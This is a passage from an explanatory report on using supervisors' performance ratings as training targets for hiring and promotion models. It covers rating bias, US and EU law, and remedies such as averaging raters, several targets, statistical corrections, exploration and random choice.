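The method doesn't use performance ratings, so it avoids their errors. For example, two résumés that differ only in a career break would reveal Model A's penalty. But the right answer comes from the job advertisement, and the test doesn't show that the listed qualifications help anyone do the job. Also, whenever Castleman and colleagues made one applicant better qualified, that applicant had everything the other had and more, whereas real choices are often between people with different strengths. Accuracy fell by about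 nine points on average when the researchers used real résumés posted on Reddit.

### What the law expects of the criterion

In the United States, an employer can be liable for a selection method that has adverse impact, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The people suing must first show that the method disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the method as job-related, typically by showing that its scores predict performance. If performance is measured by supervisors' ratings, this defence depends on how well the ratings reflect actual performance.

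In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court criticized a study that checked employment tests against supervisors' rankings. A paper mill had used general ability tests to decide who could enter its better-paid jobs, and black employees sued. Shortly before the trial, an expert hired by the company compared employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings of them. The supervisors had compared employees in pairs and said who did the better job, but were not told what "better" meant. The Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had considered, or whether they had all considered the same things. It also objected that the study covered only experienced white workers, while the company gave the tests to younger, less experienced applicants, many of whom were not white.

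Three years later, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how an employer should validate a test. The Guidelines allowed supervisors' ratings as a criterion but warned that subjective evaluations could be biased, and called for carefully developed rating methods and instructions. They also said that selection scores should not influence the judgements later used to validate them. A company would break that rule if its supervisors could see a model's predictions before rating people.

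The Guidelines are better known for the four-fifths ratio. If one group's selection rate was less than 80 percent of another's, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the ratio was only ever a rule of thumb. Software developers often mistake it for a legal test. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women fails the rule, although hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the two rates.

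Biased ratings can't distort a comparison of selection rates, though they can distort the other tests. In the earlier example, Model A recommends 500 men and 440 women, while Model B recommends 500 of each, so only this comparison favours Model B. But Model A's ratio is 88 percent, above the four-fifths threshold. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model making random predictions would also pass, and that developers can remove inputs and rebuild a model until it does. They therefore recommend using selection rates together with tests of accuracy, but warn that technical methods alone can't fully detect biased labels.

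In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines on adverse impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for job discrimination, voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths ratio, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). An earlier National Law Review article gave January 2027 as the expected effective date and said the change would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

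The Justice Department's opinion matters most for the criterion because, under it, an employer would seldom have to show that its ratings measured anything. According to Mondaq, the opinion would presume that selection methods are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Former EEOC leaders say this conflicts with decades of Supreme Court decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The EEOC's vote doesn't repeal the law on adverse impact or overturn *Albemarle*, and private lawsuits have produced most of the case law, so an employer may still have to defend its ratings in court.

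The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and evaluating workers as high-risk. Their developers must use data that are relevant and as free of errors as possible, check the data for bias, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Under such a rule, the developer of the retail chain's model would have to state what a rating from 1 to 4 is supposed to measure. The chain's supervisors have probably never agreed on this.

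## Ways to obtain a better target

The retail chain could start by telling its supervisors what a rating from 1 to 4 is supposed to measure. It could also collect ratings differently, record several outcomes, correct the ratings on file, hire some applicants its model would reject, or let software do the rating. These remedies address different errors, and none addresses them all.

### Better ratings from supervisors

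An employer can reduce disagreement between supervisors by averaging several opinions. If *k* equally well-informed supervisors rate a manager independently, the reliability of their average is

*k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the interrater reliability of a single rating. Starting from 0.45, the estimate for ratings that affect pay and promotion, two supervisors reach 0.62 and three reach 0.71. The difficulty is finding a second and third person who have seen the work.

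Extra raters help most when an employer has to judge one person or test a model. They help less with training, because a model already averages over many employees. An employer that can pay for only 2,000 ratings will usually learn more from rating 2,000 managers once than from rating 1,000 managers twice. Both plans average out the same amount of rater error, but the first covers twice as many managers.

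Averaging ratings from several supervisors does not remove a bias they all share. In the earlier example, a bias of 0.12 points produced a group gap of 0.30 standard deviations. With the average of three ratings, the gap would be 0.38 standard deviations, because averaged ratings vary less than single ratings but the bias stays the same.

Behaviour-based scales address vague wording. The form might say that a 3 means every deputy has run the store alone for a week, instead of asking whether a manager is "good with staff". Psychologists worked on such scales for decades, with little success. Adler, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings*, recall that Landy and Farr, who had developed many of the scales, called for a moratorium on the research in 1980. Later reviews suggested that users may accept these scales more readily, but found little evidence that they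 make ratings more reliable or valid.

Frame-of-reference training tries to give supervisors a common standard. A trainer explains each part of the job, shows what poor, average and good work look like, and has supervisors practise on examples. A 1994 analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that this improved rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. A 2012 update by Roch and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.50, which would make a typical trained rater more accurate than about 69 percent of untrained ones.

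Researchers usually measure rating accuracy by having raters score the same recorded performance and comparing their scores with experts' scores. A supervisor at work has to notice the performance first, and may have reasons not to report it honestly. The critics of ratings in Adler and colleagues accept that training makes raters agree a bit more, but say it has not markedly improved ratings in organisations. They think most supervisors already know how to rate accurately but lack a reason to do so, since few employers reward accurate ratings or penalise inflated ones.

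Collecting ratings only for research removes some of the reasons to distort them, and supervisors agree more about such ratings, with a reliability of 0.61. The chain could ask for a confidential second rating that never enters a manager's file. It could honestly promise that this rating won't affect the person rated if it is used to train a hiring model, but not if it is used to train a promotion model that will later score the same managers. Supervisors will still leave out anything they never noticed, such as how well a manager trains deputies.

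### The debate on abolishing ratings

Some psychologists think employers should drop ratings rather than try to fix them. Adler and colleagues wrote up a 2015 debate on the question, held at an American conference of industrial psychologists. The organisers assigned the sides, so speakers did not necessarily hold the views they argued for.

Alan Colquitt of the drug company Eli Lilly, the psychologist Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane of the clothing retailer Gap argued for abolishing performance ratings. Both companies had already given up annual ratings. The three called performance rating a failed experiment after nearly a century of research and argued that nobody can tell good ratings from bad ones outside a laboratory. If one supervisor gives 4s and 5s and another gives 2s and 3s, the first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better staff. Telling supervisors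 to avoid high scores could therefore make ratings worse.

Rating people is also expensive. The debate's moderator, Elaine Pulakos, cited an estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on performance management and other employees about 40. With training, software and other costs, the total can exceed $35 million a year at a company of 10,000 people.

Seymour Adler, Michael Campion and Amy Grubb replied that employers judge performance whether or not they write down a number. Many companies that announced the end of ratings still had managers enter a recommended percentage for each person's raise or bonus, which the three defenders count as a rating. They added that written comments alone are less reliable than scores, and that strong performers tend to leave employers who don't reward their performance. Their proposals were mostly familiar: calibration meetings, clearer descriptions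 of each grade, and feedback from colleagues and customers.

The speakers were mainly discussing how to manage people, but the defenders' point about raises also matters for HR algorithms. If the chain abolished ratings, its data scientists would probably train on raises or promotions instead. A raise reflects the supervisor's opinion, but also the year's budget and whether the employee had threatened to leave, so the new target would still include the supervisor's judgement and would be more contaminated.

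The critics' argument is weakest on what should replace ratings. They said employers could decide pay, promotion and dismissal without ratings, probably better than before, but left the explanation of how for another article.

### Several targets instead of one

The chain could keep the separate scores that supervisors now merge into one, and train a model on each. It would then rank people by a formula such as

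score = *w* × predicted output + (1 − *w*) × predicted helping

In principle, this does not reduce accuracy. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so two well-fitted models give the same ranking as one model trained on the combined score with the same weights. Managers choose *w* openly, once, for everyone, whereas the ranking in the earlier example of two workers depended on weights that no supervisor had recorded.

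The weights can also determine which group scores higher. At the retail company that Benson and colleagues studied, women averaged slightly higher than men on performance but lower on potential. A rating that combined the two would favour men unless performance had at least 71 percent of the weight. Whoever sets the weights should know this, though it is not a reason to choose 71 percent.

Separate targets require more data because the employer has to record every outcome for the same people. Benson and colleagues had both ratings and sales for only 1,062 of the 29,809 employees in their data. Different departments often hold the records. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that a couple of companies now buy software through a kind of council, so that the performance management team can't choose a system whose data the hiring team can't use.

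Halo causes another problem, because it makes one supervisor's separate scores very similar. The correlations that Hoffman and colleagues found (0.81 for one rater scoring two dimensions, and 0.21 and 0.15 for two raters scoring the same dimension or different ones) show how little is left. The share of the difference between two dimension scores that a second rater would also see is about

(2 × 0.21 − 2 × 0.15)/(2 − 2 × 0.81) = 0.32

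The differences between dimensions are small, and two thirds of their variance comes from the individual rater, so a model needs data on many employees to learn from the remaining third. The chain would do better to take its targets from different sources, such as sales to measure output and colleagues' reports to measure helping.

*Artificial Intelligence in HR Management*, ESSEC business school's summary of the article by Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich, agrees that several indicators would be ideal but says they are hard to combine. It advises employers to choose reasonable measures and stick with them. Keeping the same measures makes results comparable from year to year, but it also gives staff longer to learn what the measures reward.

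### Correcting the ratings on file

An employer that can't collect new ratings can try to correct the old ones. The simplest correction for leniency is to subtract each supervisor's average from the ratings they gave, so that a 3.4 from a supervisor who averages 3.4 counts the same as a 3.0 from one who averages 3.0.

With small teams this overcorrects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the average for a team of eight would vary by about 0.14 through luck alone. If supervisors' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best adjustment removes only part of the difference from the company average:

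0.2²/(0.2² + 0.4²/8) = 2/3

Adjusting ratings by each supervisor's average assumes that all teams are equally good, so it penalises staff whose team really is better. An employer can check whether a supervisor is lenient by following staff who change supervisors. If ratings typically rise by 0.4 points when people move from one supervisor to another, and fall by 0.4 when they move back, the second supervisor is probably more lenient. But many people move because their work has improved or got worse, which could also change their ratings.

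Bias against a group is harder to repair. Suppose supervisors give high ratings to 400 of 1,000 women and never overrate anyone. If they overlook a fraction α of the good managers among these women, then

share who are good = share rated high/(1 − α)

Half of the women are good managers if supervisors underrate 20 percent of the good ones (α = 0.2), but only 40 percent are if supervisors underrate none (α = 0). The chain's file would look the same in both cases, even with a million ratings, so α has to be estimated from other evidence, such as sales goals, experiments with identical work, or outside assessors who rate a sample again. If assessors found that supervisors had underrated 20 of 100 good women, the estimate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It would also be too low if the assessors shared the supervisors' prejudice.

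Knowing α for women as a group may still not be enough. In the earlier example, supervisors had underrated 100 good women because of career breaks. Dividing every woman's predicted chance of being good by 0.8 would leave the order among the women unchanged, so those 100 would still rank below women who had never taken a break. The chain would also have to know which women its supervisors had underrated.

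### Corrections that the law allows

Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of ways to make models fairer, often without asking whether an employer could legally use them. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 328 articles with American and European employment law in mind. Its main test is whether the finished system requires an applicant's race or gender as an input, because the law generally forbids treating applicants differently based on their group. Developers can probably use this information while building and comparing models, although no American court has ruled on the question.

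| Method | Likely legal in US hiring | Effect according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or copy more examples from a small group | Yes | Helps most if the inputs predict performance differently in that group |
| Even out the groups' outcomes in the training data | Yes | Reduces the group gap, with a small loss of accuracy |
| Remove inputs that differ greatly between groups | Yes | Reduces the group gap, but usually also validity |
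| Penalise group gaps while training the model | Yes | Can reduce adverse impact while maintaining validity |
| Transform each applicant's inputs according to group | No | Can reduce bias with little loss of validity |
| Train a separate model for each group | No | Can improve validity and reduce adverse impact |
| Change scores or cut-offs by group afterwards | No | Tends to harm validity more than earlier corrections |

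Employers therefore probably can't use some of the methods that work best. The legal methods also need a lot of data. Hickman and colleagues cite a minimum of 300 people to compare two groups when a penalty is added to a traditional selection system, and more for several groups, so MultiCo's 40 top performers would have been far too few.

The review describes the law as of 2024, before the Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's vote on the Uniform Guidelines. Employers can now be less sure that the law allows them to use race even while developing a model.

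Most of these methods reduce a difference between groups regardless of its cause. As with the bonus for minority applicants discussed earlier, the ratings can't show whether reducing the difference corrects a bias or creates one. The review therefore recommends checking the target for bias before training.

### Trying applicants the model is unsure about

None of these repairs adds information about people the employer turned away. An employer can get that information by selecting some applicants about whom its model has little data. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and one interview in ten led to a hire.

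One study compared two models that chose whom to interview. Both predicted an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12 percent, give or take 1 point, and another has 10 percent, give or take 5. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model ranks the second higher because it uses the upper ends of the two ranges, 13 and 15 percent. If applicants like the second do badly in interviews, the prediction falls. As the model gets data on more of them, its uncertainty and the bonus also shrink.

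| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. The exploring model was not programmed to increase diversity, but it chose more of these applicants because they were rare in the training data, which made their prospects less certain.

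The hiring figures for the models are estimates, because many of the applicants they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred how these applicants would have done from similar ones who were interviewed. This works only if screeners weren't acting on relevant information missing from the data. Screeners never met the applicants, but they could see more detail than the data included, such as which university someone had attended. The researchers therefore tested the assumption, using the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. If screeners could spot good applicants in ways the data didn't capture, those who let fewer through should have chosen better ones, but they didn't.

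The exploring model used race and gender as inputs, which would probably be illegal under the test in the 2024 review. Without them, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. The 14 percent figure is therefore more relevant to employers.

Li and colleagues also gave the standard model a quota, so that its choices matched the make-up of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 percent, partly because the quota forced it to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, however strong or weak that batch was. In simulations described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotas could lead to better hires by offsetting biased scores. The two studies measured applicant quality differently. The simulation's designers assigned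 each candidate a true quality, whereas Li and colleagues counted an applicant as good if the company would have hired them, so anyone whom interviewers wrongly rejected counted as a failure.

The study's main limit as evidence about performance ratings is that its models were trained to predict who would be hired, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a rating. Within this small and unusual group, the models' scores were mostly positively related to high ratings, while the recruiters' preferences were, if anything, negatively related. Li and colleagues call this evidence noisy. They also saw little learning by either model during the 18 months they tested. The evidence that exploring speeds up learning comes from simulations in which they steadily raised the quality of one group of applicants, and the exploring model learned of this change sooner.

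Exploring would be slower and more expensive with ratings as the target, because each rating requires hiring someone and waiting a year. If the chain hired ten unusual applicants, their average rating would have a standard error of about 0.13 points, as large as the bias in the earlier example. The chain could instead explore when choosing whom to interview, since a mistake there would waste only a few hours.

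Hiring some candidates to learn how they perform can fill in missing ratings but can't correct biased ones. If supervisors underrate women, hiring more women makes the model's estimates of their performance more precise but still too low.

### Choosing at random

Yakubovich, Tambe and Cappelli make randomisation one of their three principles for using AI in personnel management, along with reasoning about causes and involving employees. ESSEC gives the example of two strong candidates whom an algorithm rates as an 80 percent and a 90 percent match. Because the scores are likely to contain errors, it suggests picking one at random.

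A rough calculation supports this. Suppose two candidates are at the 80th and 90th percentiles of scores that correlate 0.4 with true performance. The higher scorer would perform better only about 55 percent of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss instead of hiring the higher scorer would lower the expected performance of the person hired by about 0.09 standard deviations.

In return, the employer gets cleaner data. Recruiters may choose applicants based on something that isn't in the file, such as a talent for managing people, which is how the degree in the earlier example came to look harmful. Choosing by coin toss removes that influence. Cowgill's theory gives another reason to choose some applicants at random. Recruiters' inconsistency used to create some accidental experiments, and a model that always picks the top score ends them.

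Collecting enough data takes time, though, because detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two kinds of hire with 80 percent probability requires about 390 people of each kind. An employer that chooses randomly between strong candidates learns nothing about weak ones, so ESSEC also recommends occasionally retraining the algorithm on people who don't fit its criteria.

Employees may accept random choice more readily than managers expect, although applicants rejected this way may still want a better reason. According to ESSEC, research shows that people see random choice as fair when outcomes are complex and uncertain.

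### Ratings made by software

Employers have also begun to use AI in the rating process. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan Chase was letting employees draft year-end reviews with the bank's own language model. The supervisor still decides the rating when software only drafts the text, so the target changes little. Software that grades the work, for example by scoring recorded customer calls, produces a new target.

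Suppose the chain trains software to predict supervisors' ratings from managers' work records, then uses the predictions as the official ratings. As in any model trained on ratings, random error and differences in leniency would largely average out, but a bias against a group would remain in the predictions to the extent that the records reveal who belongs to it. A manager's gender is hard to infer from stock figures but easy to infer from recorded calls. A hiring model trained on machine ratings of calls could therefore learn nearly the same bias as one trained on the supervisors' own ratings.

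A general-purpose language model with written instructions wouldn't copy the chain's supervisors in this way, but it could have biases of its own. Hickman and colleagues note that automatic transcription is less accurate for Black speakers and people with accents, which could lower their scores even if the model grades the transcripts fairly. If one model grades everyone, any quirk in its grading also affects everyone's scores. Two runs of the same software may agree almost perfectly, so high reliability would be weak evidence that the grades are right. Software can also grade only work that leaves a record, and coaching a deputy often leaves none.

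Supervisors may not accept the results. Hickman and colleagues cite research showing that people often resist an algorithm's recommendations. Letting them change its output makes them more willing to use it, but tends to make decisions less accurate. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that companies that let managers override the recommendations of hiring tests made worse hires. Neither finding concerns performance ratings, where a supervisor has watched the employee for a year and may have information the software lacks.

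Supervisors who change machine ratings selectively would reintroduce the rater effects that the software had removed. Suppose a supervisor's opinion differs from the machine rating by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the supervisor overrules the machine only when its rating seems too low. Ratings would rise by 0.12 points on average, and the supervisor's favourites would gain the most. An employer can limit the damage by storing the machine's rating and the supervisor's change separately.

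To find out whether the software has improved the target, the chain would need an outcome that neither the software nor the supervisors produced. It could check which set of ratings better predicts how well managers' former deputies do once they run their own branches. Without such a comparison, the chain knows only that its new proxy is more consistent than the old one, and it may not be more accurate.
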